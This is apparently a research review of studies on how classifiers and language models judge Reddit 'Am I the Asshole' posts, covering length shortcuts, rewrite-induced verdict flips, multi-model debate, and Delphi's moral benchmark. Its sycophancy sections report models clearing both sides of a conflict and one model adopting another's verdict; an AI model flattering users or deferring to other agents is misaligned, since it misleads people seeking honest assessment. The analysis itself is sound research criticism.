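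Henderson and colleagues studied a third task, predicting how one particular commenter will judge a post. A score on any of these tasks is weak evidence of performance on the others.

### Two high scores on posts

Some studies report much higher accuracy on posts. Alhassan, Zhang and Schlegel (2022) reached 87% to 88% in *‘Am I the Bad One’?*, but the way they balanced their data probably explains most of the difference.

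Their full collection has about 110,000 posts, and the narrator was at fault in 24,105 of them. On these data, RoBERTa classified only 183 of the 27,680 narrators in the test set as at fault, and two of the other models classified none that way. The researchers then made two balanced sets, each with 24,000 at-fault posts and 24,000 not-at-fault posts. They describe one set as containing posts of 316 to 512 words and the other as containing only longer posts. But the collection has too few at-fault posts to fill both sets. Almost certainly, they applied the length limits only to the not-at-fault posts and used nearly all the at-fault posts, of any length, in both sets.

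In the set of supposedly long posts, any post under 512 words would then be an at-fault post. More than three-quarters of the posts in the full collection are that short. A model that labeled only the narrators of short posts as at fault would identify about 75% of the at-fault narrators and mislabel none of the others, for an overall accuracy of about 87.5%. RoBERTa identified 75% of the at-fault narrators, mislabeled 1% of the others, and had an accuracy of 87%. It processes only the start of a long post, but its input still shows whether a post ends before the limit. Alhassan and colleagues suggest that longer posts have more regular patterns for a model to learn, but a length cue fits the numbers better.

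In *Classifying Reasonability in Retellings of Personal Events Shared on Social Media*, Haworth, Grover and colleagues compared how well a post's text and information about the post and its author predict the verdict. They used 13,748 posts, half of them judged YTA, after excluding posts on which commenters were divided. A model with 105 measurements of the text predicted the verdict correctly 61% of the time. A model with facts such as the post's score, its number of comments and the age of the author's account was correct 78% of the time, and adding the text didn't improve it.

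Most of that advantage may come from information that did not exist when the narrator posted. Scores and comments accumulate while readers are judging the conflict, so they partly result from the verdict. The most useful feature was the narrator's comment karma, roughly the votes on all their Reddit comments. Haworth and colleagues suggest that readers may trust narrators with higher karma. But they collected the data after voting had ended, so the total probably includes votes on the narrator's replies in the same thread. Readers who blame a narrator may also downvote those replies.

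### Words that go with blame

To find the wording associated with each verdict, Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues ran a pattern-finding program on 5,000 posts. It scores each pattern by information gain, which measures how much knowing whether a post contains the pattern reduces uncertainty about the label. The scores for the forum's verdicts were tiny, at 0.005 or less. One of the more striking patterns, a religious noun closely followed by a legal one, appeared in 28 posts, and the verdict cleared the narrator in all of them. The paper's examples of this pattern are phrases such as "mother in law".

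BERT's predictions followed the patterns more closely than the forum's verdicts did. Words for parents had an information gain of 0.030 for BERT's predictions and 0.005 for the forum's verdicts. The forum cleared 78% of narrators who mentioned a parent, a few points above its rate for all narrators. BERT cleared 69% of them, compared with about 56% of all narrators.

The model seems to exaggerate a weak cue, though some exaggeration is expected. Real votes depend on details and on who happens to be reading, while a classifier has to turn small differences in probability into definite answers. The cue is somewhat informative, because parents often have power over their children and may abuse it. But it describes posts as a group, and other mothers' bad behavior is no reason to favor a narrator who stole from hers.

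*Author as Character and Narrator* tested many more features on 38,060 posts of at least 500 words. The table lists some of its findings and one from *The Blame Game* (Xi and Singh, 2023), which analyzed how about 32,700 posts describe the narrator and the other people involved. The last two columns are possible interpretations, not results.

| Feature of the post | More common with | How it could reflect what happened | How it could mislead a model |
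|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete words | NTA | the narrator has specific facts to report | a practiced liar also gives details |
| Words of fear | NTA | someone threatened the narrator | a narrator can exaggerate |
| Tentative words, such as "if" and "or" | YTA | the narrator doubts that the act was right | some people always write cautiously |
| Words such as "think" and "feel" | YTA | the narrator has opinions but few facts to offer | a thoughtful person may explain more |
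| Words of dominance about oneself (Xi and Singh) | YTA | the narrator gave orders or used power | a confident tone isn't misconduct |
| "Edit" | YTA | it doesn't, since the edit usually follows criticism | it reveals the verdict |

The differences in *Author as Character and Narrator* are all small, with the largest about 0.27 standard deviations. If that feature follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen post from the group that uses it more will score higher on it than one from the other group only about 58% of the time. Combining many cues helps a little. Zhou and colleagues' best model with 43,110 word and phrase features reached a macro F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for length alone.

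Only "edit" is clearly a shortcut. For the others, a correlation can't show whether readers responded to the wording or to the events behind it, and the two can be closely connected. In an example from *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025), a man who bought a faulty truck says that he has put off transferring the title and is running up tolls. He adds that he was "vengefully self righteous" at first and is now overthinking it. The paper marks this passage as an admission of fault or bias, a possible sign of an unreliable narrator. The passage also reports the conduct that readers have to judge, so a model that ignored it would miss what he did.

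### Passive voice and victims

The research on grammar shows most clearly why it matters whether the facts stay fixed. *The Impact of the #MeToo Movement on Language at Court* (2022) describes an experiment in which people read invented reports of a rape. The grammatical subject of about three-quarters of the sentences was the victim in some reports and the perpetrator in others. Readers were more likely to assign the victim some responsibility when the victim was the subject. Passive sentences make the victim the subject, so Zhou and colleagues expected AITA narrators who described themselves in the passive to get more blame.

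They found the reverse. The narrator was the subject of 45.8% of the passive constructions in NTA posts and 37.4% of those in YTA posts. One example is "I was removed from the bridal party." In the experiment, the researchers controlled the events and varied the grammar. On the forum, a narrator who writes such a sentence is usually reporting that somebody did something to her. The passive is then evidence of what happened, which could outweigh any harm it does to the narrator's case.

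That may not be the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues also used software to label who acts in each sentence and whom the action affects. Narrators were 23.8% of the affected parties in NTA posts and 23.2% in YTA posts, a much smaller difference than for the passive. Passives are also rare, at about 1.4 per post, and adding them to a model that already included post length didn't improve its predictions.

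Narrators made up 50.2% of all actors in YTA posts, slightly more than the 48.2% in NTA posts. This fits a psychological theory that people blame those they see as agents and excuse those they see as victims. Xi and Singh likewise found that narrators got less blame when they described themselves in less powerful terms. But *Author as Character and Narrator* found that narrators with more power and agency were more likely to be cleared.

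The disagreement may come from how the studies measure agency. Zhou and colleagues counted grammatical roles, so a narrator who writes "I needed the money" can count as an agent. *Author as Character and Narrator* used a list that rates verbs by how much control they imply, and "needed" rates low. The paper also left out posts under 500 words, which make up most of the forum. The differences are small in both studies, so neither result supports a general rule that sounding like a victim wins votes.

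Zhou and colleagues also point out that narrators who feel guilty may write differently, and readers may pick up on the guilt instead of judging the conduct. If guilty feelings usually follow real wrongdoing, a model that detects them will often be right. But it will also label anxious people who did nothing wrong as at fault, and wrongdoers who feel no guilt as blameless.

*Author as Character and Narrator* suggests a more direct test, in which researchers change a post's verbs to shift who holds power, then ask new readers for a verdict. They would need to choose the verbs carefully, because "I let her move in" and "She made me take her in" differ in tone but also describe different events.

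## Whether language models change their verdict when the telling changes

Asking new readers to judge reworded posts takes time and money, but a language model can judge thousands in a day. Researchers have therefore run the V(*f*, *t*) test on models by rewriting AITA posts and checking whether the verdicts change.

### Eleven rewrites of each post

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the most detailed of these experiments. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each of 2,939 posts from early 2025 in eleven ways. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, then judged the originals and the rewrites. Each model judged every original three times, and its most common verdict became the reference. The flip rate is the share of verdicts on rewrites that differed from that reference.

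| Rewrite | Example | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a sentence | the narrator's height, age and weight | 7.9% |
| Change a trivial detail | a conversation now takes place at breakfast | 6.9% |
| Add an irrelevant detail | the weather was unusually warm | 8.1% |
| Narrator expresses guilt | "I feel like I messed up here" | 10.5% |
| Others blame the narrator | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 11.6% |
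| Narrator admits a pattern | "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | 12.1% |
| Narrator defends the act | "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 11.0% |
| Others support the narrator | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 9.1% |
| Other party has a pattern | "They've done this kind of thing before" | 10.6% |
| First person without forum idiom | "AITA for" becomes "Am I at fault for" | 21.3% |
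| Third person | "I" becomes "the main person" | 27.3% |

The first three rewrites are surface edits, the next six add a persuasion cue, and the last two change the point of view. All four models changed their verdicts least often after surface edits and most often after a change in point of view.

| Model | Three verdicts on the original not identical | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Point of view |
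|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All models | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Models pick their words partly at random, so they sometimes give different verdicts on an unchanged post. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits cause about as much change as this randomness does. But their comparison makes the models look steadier than they are, because it measures randomness by whether three verdicts on the same post all match, while each rewrite got only one verdict. Suppose a model blames a certain narrator 10% of the time and otherwise clears her. Its three verdicts will fail to match 27% of the time, but a fourth will differ from the majority of the first three only about 12% of the time. By the same reasoning,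 randomness alone should make GPT-4.1 flip on less than 3% of posts. Surface edits made it flip on 7.3%, so even trivial edits seem to have some effect on it.

Verdicts on the point-of-view rewrites flipped far more often than chance by either measure. Some flips, such as a move from NTA to NAH, still clear the narrator. About 55% of the point-of-view flips changed whether the narrator was at fault, or roughly 13% of all verdicts on those rewrites.

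Flips were most common on posts where the model was already unsure. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 15 verdicts from each model on 200 unaltered posts and calculated the normalized entropy,

NE = −(1/log 5) Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the share of verdicts that went to code *k*. It is 0 if all the verdicts match and 1 if all five codes are equally common. At 0.05, which corresponds to a split of about 98 to 2 between two codes, their statistical model predicts a flip rate of 15% to 25%. At 0.4, about a two-to-one split, it predicts 35% to 55%. The paper's abstract gives correlations between entropy and flips of 0.37 to 0.71, but its results section gives 0.23 to 0.49. The lower range is probably the better guide, because the results section explains how the researchers avoided using the same verdict in both measures.

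When a model is almost evenly split between two verdicts, a small shift in its assessment is enough to change its answer, so a flip rate doesn't show how far the assessment moved.

### A sentence of self-defense

In the paper's main example, a man had often seen his girlfriend suffer severe anxiety after drinking caffeine. While he was making himself tea, she asked for an Earl Grey. He asked if she was sure and tried to nudge her to change her mind. She felt judged, and worried that she couldn't come to him if she became anxious later. He wrote that he knew she could make her own decisions, and ended by asking whether he was the asshole.

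Three of the four models answered NAH and one answered NTA. Gemini then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." The three models that had answered NAH switched to YTA. Claude's explanation now called him "paternalistic", and Qwen's called him "judgmental and unsupportive", though he had done the same things as before.

This post is an extreme case. The four models gave 44 verdicts across its eleven rewrites, and 26 of them (59%) flipped, compared with an average of 12.4% across all posts. Adding a sentence of self-defense raised the share of YTA verdicts by only 1.9 percentage points on average, while adding a claim that other people blamed the narrator shifted verdicts toward blame by 4.3 points.

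The three cues meant to help the narrator changed 1,404 verdicts from clearing the narrator to blaming them, and 938 the other way. Most of the original verdicts had cleared the narrator, so more of them could move toward blame. The counts are good evidence that the cues didn't help the narrator, but weaker evidence that they hurt.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose the tea post partly because NAH verdicts flip easily, but they give two figures for how often this happens, 30.2% and 54.0%. The lower one fits their other results better. The 54.0% comes from a set of figures in which NTA verdicts flip 8.9% of the time and every other kind flips at least 29.8% of the time. Since NTA made up 55.6% of the original verdicts, those figures imply an overall flip rate of at least 18%, well above the 12.4% they report.

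### What else changed with the point of view

The point-of-view rewrites came with different instructions from the original posts. The prompt for an original post described it as coming from AITA and listed the forum's five codes as choices. The prompt for a first-person rewrite described it as an ethical dilemma and listed labels such as "At_Fault" and "No_One_At_Fault". These labels don't mean quite the same thing as the codes. For example, someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault, but few people would call her an asshole for it.

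The third-person rewrites changed even more. Gemini had instructions to use neutral language, which would remove some of the narrator's tone, and to refer to people by their roles. In one example, "he gave me his old gaming chair" became a sentence about "their partner" and "the main person". This drops the partner's gender, and because "they" could refer to either person, a reader may have trouble telling who did what. The judges still had to decide whether the main person was "the asshole", so this version kept some of the forum's idiom.

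The human check of the rewrites was limited. Two reviewers read 100 texts and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict, but one noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8. Their rate of agreement implies that they flagged only one text in common. If the sample covered all eleven types of rewrite evenly, it included only about 18 changes in point of view. Li and colleagues' Chinese translations of AITA posts raised a similar problem, because a rewrite or translation can keep the events but soften them.

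Researchers would need verdicts on the original posts using the plain labels to separate the effect of the new text from that of the new instructions. Without that control, the 21.3% figure combines the effects of removing the forum's idiom and changing the question.

### Changing the instructions instead of the post

Changing the instructions alone can change a model's verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva drew a sample of 1,200 texts, 100 of them unaltered posts, with equal numbers that GPT-4.1 had judged YTA, NTA, ESH and NAH. In the main experiment, the models had given a verdict and then a reason. On the unaltered posts, asking for the reason first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions into the system message, where developers usually put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. The 22.5% is an average across models that differed widely, with 39% for GPT-4.1 and 11% for Claude.

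These rates are close to the 21.3% for removing the forum's idiom, but they come from a sample with more of the fragile verdicts, so we can't subtract one from the other to find the effect of the text.

Removing the instructions changed the verdicts most. The models received only the dilemma and could answer in any form, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. The share of YTA verdicts fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth of the replies gave no verdict. The 38.2% is higher than it would be for ordinary posts because the sample contained so many cases that GPT-4.1 had decided against the narrator.

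Free-form replies have no verdict code, so another model had to label them. The paper's methods section lists GPT-4.1-mini as the labeler, but a table note lists Gemini. In a check of 59 replies, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with one human rater on 48% and with the other on 56%. It labeled 40% of those replies as having no verdict, while the raters did so for 15% to 19%. If more than half of its "no verdict" labels were also wrong in the main sample, and all of those replies actually blamed the narrator, the YTA share would be about 21%. Labeling errors of this kind could therefore explain some of the drop, but not all.

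The labeler was much more reliable on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator at all. By that measure, 775 verdicts changed from blaming to clearing the narrator when the instructions were removed, and 100 changed the other way.

A gentle reply is easily mistaken for an approving one. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* used a model to rewrite AITA comments that blamed the narrator so that they acknowledged the narrator's side more. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of the rewrites, but common measures of sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users, scored the rewrites as more sycophantic than the originals.

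According to the paper's abstract, only 35.7% of verdicts matched "across all three protocols", a figure that seems to include the free-form replies. In an appendix, the three sets of instructions that asked for a code led to the same verdict 59% to 68% of the time, depending on the model.

Longer reasoning before answering made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three sets of instructions 67.8% of the time without extended reasoning and 69.2% with it. DeepSeek V3 did so 58.6% of the time, and R1, the reasoning version, did so 61.3% of the time.

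### When the telling is evidence

A changed verdict is a mistake only if the change in the telling should not have mattered. Suppose a quarter of narrators leave out something damaging, and 40% of them insist that they did nothing wrong, compared with 20% of candid narrators. Among 100 narrators, 10 who left something out and 15 candid ones will insist on their innocence. A reader who sees a narrator do this should raise the chance of a damaging omission from 25% to 40%. That could be enough to change the verdict in a close case.

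In the experiment, Gemini added this sentence to every post, so it carried no information about what the narrator had left out. The models had no way to detect this, so a model that responds sensibly to such a sentence in real posts would look unstable here. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept this point for the persuasion cues, but not for surface edits or changes in point of view, which they expected to leave verdicts unchanged.

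Some cues also changed the facts slightly. Gemini was instructed to remove anything that contradicted the self-defense it added for a narrator, and in one post it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up", which removed the fact that the narrator regretted losing their temper. The man with the tea no longer asked whether he was wrong, and a reader could take that as a sign that he really was judging his girlfriend.

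The two point-of-view rewrites moved verdicts in both directions at similar rates. Together they changed 1,852 verdicts from clearing the narrator to blaming and 1,254 the other way, each roughly 12% to 15% of the verdicts that could have moved in that direction. These results don't fit well with either careful judgment or favoritism toward the user. A careful judge might treat point of view as evidence and trust a first-person story less because the accused is telling it, and so should be kinder to "the main person" in a third-person version. A model that favors its user should be harsher in that version, because the user is no longer the one being judged.

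In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models given ambiguous social situations adopted the narrator's interpretation in 13 of 36 first-person versions and 7 of 36 third-person ones. The difference is in the direction one would expect from a model that sides with its user, but with so few cases it could easily be chance.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had people check the rewrites but did not ask them for verdicts, so the models' flip rates have no human baseline. Collecting those verdicts would show whether human readers also respond to these cues. If people changed their verdicts as often as the models did, the models would be reproducing a human tendency.

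### Irrelevant text and other judges

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem by adding text that had nothing to do with the narrator and so gave no evidence about what the narrator did. They took short first-person accounts of everyday experiences from a psychological database and rewrote them to address the reader as "you". A pleasant one might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They excluded events as serious as a death in the family. For 250 AITA posts, they put one of these texts in the system message, before the model read the conflict.

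The team measured how much the probability of each verdict changed, as well as whether the verdict flipped. Across GPT-4.1 and three small open models, the largest average change in a verdict's probability was 28.16 percentage points. Unpleasant texts generally had the largest effects, but they did not consistently make the models harsher or more lenient toward narrators. The direction was clearer on short situations from Commonsense Norm Bank, where unpleasant texts made the models more likely to call an act wrong.

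These numbers are averages of absolute changes, which can't be negative, so any sensitivity to extra text raises them. Comparison with neutral texts helps separate the effect of an unpleasant experience from the effect of adding words. In a third set of scenarios, each a choice between a clearly better and a clearly worse action, unpleasant texts lowered the probability of the better action by as much as 30 points compared with no added text, but by at most 9 compared with neutral text. Much of the effect in these scenarios therefore came from adding any text at all.

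Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably reduce the effect in those scenarios, and it increased the effect for two of the small models. GPT-4.1 was consistently less sensitive than the others. Shaw and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to larger models. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026) found in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* that a user's implied profession also changed how wrong two small models rated acts such as breaking the law.

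Another model's opinion can influence a model's verdict even more. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss the 1,000 most contested posts from a collection of 3,272. In one format, two models gave verdicts and reasons independently, then read each other's answers and could change their own. In the other, they took turns, so the second model saw the first one's verdict before giving its own.

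When GPT-4.1 and Claude answered independently, they agreed in the first round on 66% of posts. GPT-4.1 then read Claude's reasons on the remaining posts and changed its verdict on about 9% of them. When GPT-4.1 answered after Claude, the two agreed in the first round on nearly 90% of posts, so GPT-4.1 must have adopted Claude's verdict on roughly 70% of the posts where it would otherwise have disagreed. GPT-4.1 could read Claude's reasons in both formats, and the main difference was whether it had already given a verdict.

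Claude did not defer in the same way. When it answered second, the models agreed in the first round about 40% of the time, less often than when neither could see the other's answer.

The researchers summarized these tendencies with a statistical model. It gives each possible verdict a score,

score(*v*) = *θ* + *φ* + *α* × [1 if the model's last verdict was *v*] + *γ*₁ × *n*₁ + *γ*₂ × *n*₂.

Here *θ* is the model's general preference for that verdict and *φ* is how well the verdict suits the post. *n*₁ is the number of times other models gave the verdict in earlier rounds, and *n*₂ is the number of times they have given it in the current round. For GPT-4.1, one matching verdict earlier in the same round multiplied the odds by 9.2. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise have chosen NTA half the time, it would choose NTA about 90% of the time after one such verdict. For Claude, the odds hardly changed.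 Instructions that gave consensus as much weight as correctness made the models change their verdicts more often but did not make them agree more often.

This resembles the herding that may occur among AITA commenters, but here the researchers controlled the order of the answers.

### Clearing whoever tells the story

The experiments so far kept the same narrator. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, gave the story to the other party. They took 1,591 AITA posts that the forum had judged NTA and had GPT-4o retell each conflict from the side of the person the forum had blamed. Eleven models then judged both versions and could answer only YTA or NTA. NTA blames the other party, so a model that gives it to both narrators contradicts itself. The score is the share of pairs in which that happens:

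*S* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *s*(*p*ᵢ) × *s*(*p*′ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ and *p*′ᵢ are the two versions of a conflict, *N* is the number of pairs and *s* is 1 for an NTA verdict and 0 otherwise.

On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model, with GPT-5 at 22% and GPT-4o at 40%. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* similarly reports that models endorse users' actions 49% more often than people do.

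The score doesn't separate siding with the narrator from general leniency. A model that answered NTA at random 70% of the time would clear both sides in 49% of pairs. A model that always answered YTA would score a perfect 0, so a low score can come from consistent judgment or from blaming everyone. Reporting how often a model blamed both narrators would help distinguish the two. The models also had no NAH option, so answering NTA twice was the only way to indicate that nobody was at fault.

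The retellings are a further difficulty because GPT-4o wrote the second party's version from the first party's account alone. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry at a mother who went out for drinks without making dinner. The mother's version describes "a much-needed night with my coworkers", an excuse that the teenager's title doesn't mention. Two honest people would also report different facts, but here GPT-4o supplied the mother's.

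In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) checked the retellings in a five-week student project and found that 52% had lost important details. When only faithful pairs were counted, the measured rate of clearing both sides was 13 points lower but still substantial. Wang also found that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, cleared both sides in 49% of pairs, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V3. Longer reasoning may therefore help a model keep its verdicts consistent between narrators, even though it hardly helped with changes in instructions.

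When Cheng and colleagues put both versions in the third person, the rate fell only from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and stayed at about two-thirds for two Llama models. Retelling a story in the third person can change many individual verdicts, as it did in Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, without making a model more consistent between the two sides.

Newer models still clear both narrators. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) repeated the test on 1,000 of the pairs with four newer models. It tested each model through its programming interface (API), which most researchers use, and through the chat website that the public uses.

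| Model | Cleared both narrators, API | Cleared both narrators, chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

The posts were identical in both columns. Chat websites often add hidden instructions and other features, some of which may encourage a warmer manner, but the study could not identify which feature was responsible. Randomness is an unlikely explanation, because three runs on the websites gave the same classification for 91.4% of pairs.

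Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's lower rate on its website may partly reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony. But the rate was nearly twice as high through the same company's API, so country of origin alone can't explain the difference. The study also relied on GPT-4o's retellings, and the problems Wang found presumably affect these rates too.

The right-hand column is more relevant to people who bring their own quarrels to a chatbot. In three of the four cases, its rate is roughly twice what a researcher would find through the API.

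### Memory, genre and preference training

A model that remembers a thread could appear sensitive to the telling when it isn't. If it saw the nurse's blender post and the forum's verdict in pretraining, it might repeat that verdict from memory when given the original post but judge a rewrite on the facts. Any difference between the two answers would count as a flip.

Recall of the threads is unlikely to explain the results of Van Nuenen and Sachdeva or of the debate study, because both used posts from January to March 2025, and the debate researchers chose models whose training data probably ended before then. Recall could affect the opposing-narrator test more if its original posts are older. All of those posts had NTA verdicts, so a model that recalled the threads would clear the original narrators more often, which could raise its rate of clearing both sides.

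None of these experiments measures recall directly. Researchers could give a model the first half of a post, check whether it continues with the narrator's exact words, and compare the results for old posts and posts written after its training ended. They could also run the same rewrites on both groups. If verdicts flipped more often on old posts than on equally contested new ones, memory would be a likely cause. For models released in 2026, posts from early 2025 may have been written before training ended.

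Testing models on a recent post ensures that the thread wasn't in their training data, but thousands of similar ones may have been. Even so, the experiments don't show that the models learned their sensitivity to form from AITA. All of them were trained on huge collections of text, and the share that came from the forum is unknown. Later stages of their training could also have had the same effect.

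One of those stages uses pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred. Cheng and colleagues examined such pairs for advice questions and found that 38% of the preferred answers validated the user emotionally, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Training on these pairs could teach a model to favor whoever is speaking, even if it had never seen an AITA post. But the gap is small, and the team did not test whether it matters by training models with and without these pairs.

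One result fits the idea that the models learned the forum's habits. After the point-of-view rewrites, NTA and YTA verdicts both became less common, while ESH and NAH became more common. AITA commenters rarely choose ESH or NAH, so the models moved away from the forum's usual verdicts when its phrasing was removed. But the labels also changed, and a model may be more likely to answer "No_One_At_Fault" than NAH because of the wording alone. To learn whether the habit came from the forum, researchers would have to train two copies of a model, one with AITA threads and one without, and give both the same rewrites.

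## Delphi and the step from recorded verdicts to moral judgment

Delphi's moral training is easier to trace than GPT-4.1's or Claude's because Jiang and colleagues published the dataset they trained it on, Commonsense Norm Bank. They put Delphi online in October 2021, and by the following year people had sent it more than four million queries. Its blunt answers started a dispute over whether a record of what some people think is wrong can be used to build a system that gives moral verdicts to everyone else.

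### How Delphi turns a situation into "It's rude"

Jiang and colleagues started from UNICORN, a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). An earlier project had made UNICORN by fine-tuning T5 on question-answering tests of everyday common sense. Jiang and colleagues chose it because moral judgments often depend on ordinary facts. For example, judging whether it is all right to have a child touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing that sockets are dangerous. They then fine-tuned UNICORN on Norm Bank for about three days.

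A user can enter a situation, a question or a claim. For a situation, Delphi produces a phrase such as "It's rude" and one of three labels (good, bad or discretionary, which means the choice is up to the person). For a claim such as "women cannot be scientists", it produces "agree" or "disagree" and a phrase such as "No, women can". Delphi gives no reasons for its answers. It also can't ask for missing details, so it has no equivalent of the forum's INFO verdict.

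Delphi's answers often change sensibly with context. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations to test such changes, and Delphi was right on 88.7% of them. GPT-3 was right on 75.4% when given three examples and 72.6% when given thirty.

Delphi's method needed only a small part of Norm Bank to reach most of its accuracy. Jiang and colleagues report in the 2025 journal version that a model trained on 0.1% of the training examples, fewer than 2,000, reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for the full set. The base model had probably learned most of what it needed from earlier training, and the first examples mainly showed it what kind of answer to give. GPT-2 had likewise needed its pretraining to write relevant rules of thumb.

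### What the 92.8% measures

The best-known result is that Delphi was correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3. Delphi's figure is based on its answers to Norm Bank examples that it had not trained on. Jiang and colleagues had three Mechanical Turk workers rate whether each answer was plausible, and used the majority rating.

Workers on the same marketplace supplied the judgments in Norm Bank. Where their backgrounds are known, most were white, educated Americans. Jiang and colleagues didn't collect demographics for the people who rated Delphi's answers, but recruited them in much the same way. The 92.8% therefore measures how often Delphi's answers satisfy the kind of people it learned from. If both groups share a prejudice, an answer that repeats it counts as correct. Plausibility is also a fairly weak test, since a rater could accept both "It's rude" and "It's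 okay" for closing the door in a salesperson's face.

The comparison with GPT-3 has a separate problem, which the detailed results make visible. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Delphi | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, 30 examples | Most common label every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situations: raters found the phrase plausible | 91.2 | – | 83.9 | – |
| Claims: raters found the phrase plausible | 94.3 | – | 81.6 | – |
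| Situations: correct label, with good and discretionary combined | 93.5 | 52.3 | 68.9 | 66.1 |
| Situations: correct label out of three | 80.4 | 41.7 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| Claims: correct label | 98.0 | 68.1 | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| Reported overall score | 92.8 | 60.2 | 82.8 | – |

Delphi's overall score is the average of the two plausibility ratings, which came from human raters, while GPT-3's 60.2% is the average of two automatically counted label scores, 52.3% and 68.1%. Comparing label scores for both models would widen the gap, but the famous comparison is still misleading because GPT-3 had seen no examples of the task. Given 30 examples and scored by human raters, GPT-3 reached 82.8%, which reduced Delphi's lead to ten points.

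Thirty examples raised GPT-3's label scores by about 15 points, probably because it learned how Norm Bank uses its labels rather than much about morality. The same problem affects the 2025 version's comparison of Delphi with GPT-4, a 2023 model that scored 79.5% without examples. Jiang and colleagues conclude that developers need to teach models morality explicitly. But Delphi had trained on Norm Bank and GPT-4 had not, so part of the gap probably comes from the answer format. Both GPT models are also long outdated, so the gap can't show whether current models need this kind of training.

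Delphi's 80.4% accuracy on the three labels, which required it to separate what is good from what is optional, may matter more to someone who wants advice. Telling someone it is good to cut off a parent is quite different from saying the choice is theirs.

### Questionnaires for a model

A model that answers new questions must have learned something general from its examples. To find out what Delphi had learned, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested it with questionnaires that psychologists use with people. They used the online version, which Jiang's team had already updated to prevent racist and sexist judgments.

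People answer these questionnaires on six- or seven-point scales, but Delphi has only three labels, and its answers depend on the wording. Fraser and colleagues therefore rewrote most items as several statements and counted how many answers supported each principle. For example, they tested social acceptance with both "An action that is socially acceptable can never be wrong" and the same sentence with "right" in place of "wrong". They then gave Delphi short stories from earlier psychological studies.

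| Test | Delphi's answers |
|---|---|
| 44 items on autonomy, community and divinity as grounds for right and wrong | autonomy counted most, community least |
| 30 items on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity | care and fairness counted most, loyalty least |
| 9 items on utilitarianism, the view that the right act does the most good | agreed with caring equally about everyone, rejected harming some people to help more |
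| 8 stories about sacrificing one person to save others | wrong in all 8 |
| 5 stories about harmless but disgusting acts | wrong in all 5 |
| 16 stories about breaches of convention | wrong in 11, discretionary in none |

Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's moral judgments resemble those of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, the sort of people who wrote most of its training data. AITA's readers also put harm and fairness first when VICE surveyed them.

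The stories fit this conclusion less well than the questionnaires do. In one story, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. People whose ethics center on autonomy and harm usually don't consider this wrong, so Fraser and colleagues expected that Delphi wouldn't label it wrong either. Delphi did, and it also labeled the acts in the other four stories wrong. It gave the same label to putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. In an earlier study, 330 people rated such breaches of convention an average of 0.2 on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4.

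Agreeing with a general moral statement and applying it to a case are different tasks, and Delphi may have learned them from different examples. It rejected every statement in favor of harming some people to help others, but it approved of switching a runaway streetcar onto a track where it would kill one worker instead of five. It rejected pushing a man off a bridge to stop the same streetcar. Many people also treat these two cases differently, but other inconsistencies are harder to defend. On a ten-point scale, Delphi's support was 3.5 for the statement that an act can never be wrong if it is a religious tradition. Its support rose to 10 when "in accordance with the scriptures" replaced "a religious tradition".

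### Political issues and human rights

Rystrøm (2023), in *Apolitical Intelligence?*, compared Delphi's judgments with American political opinion, using data from ISideWith, a website that matches people with political parties based on their views. Rystrøm turned the site's yes-or-no questions on social issues into statements, had GPT-3.5 write variations of each, and recorded the probabilities Delphi gave to "yes", "no" and "neutral".

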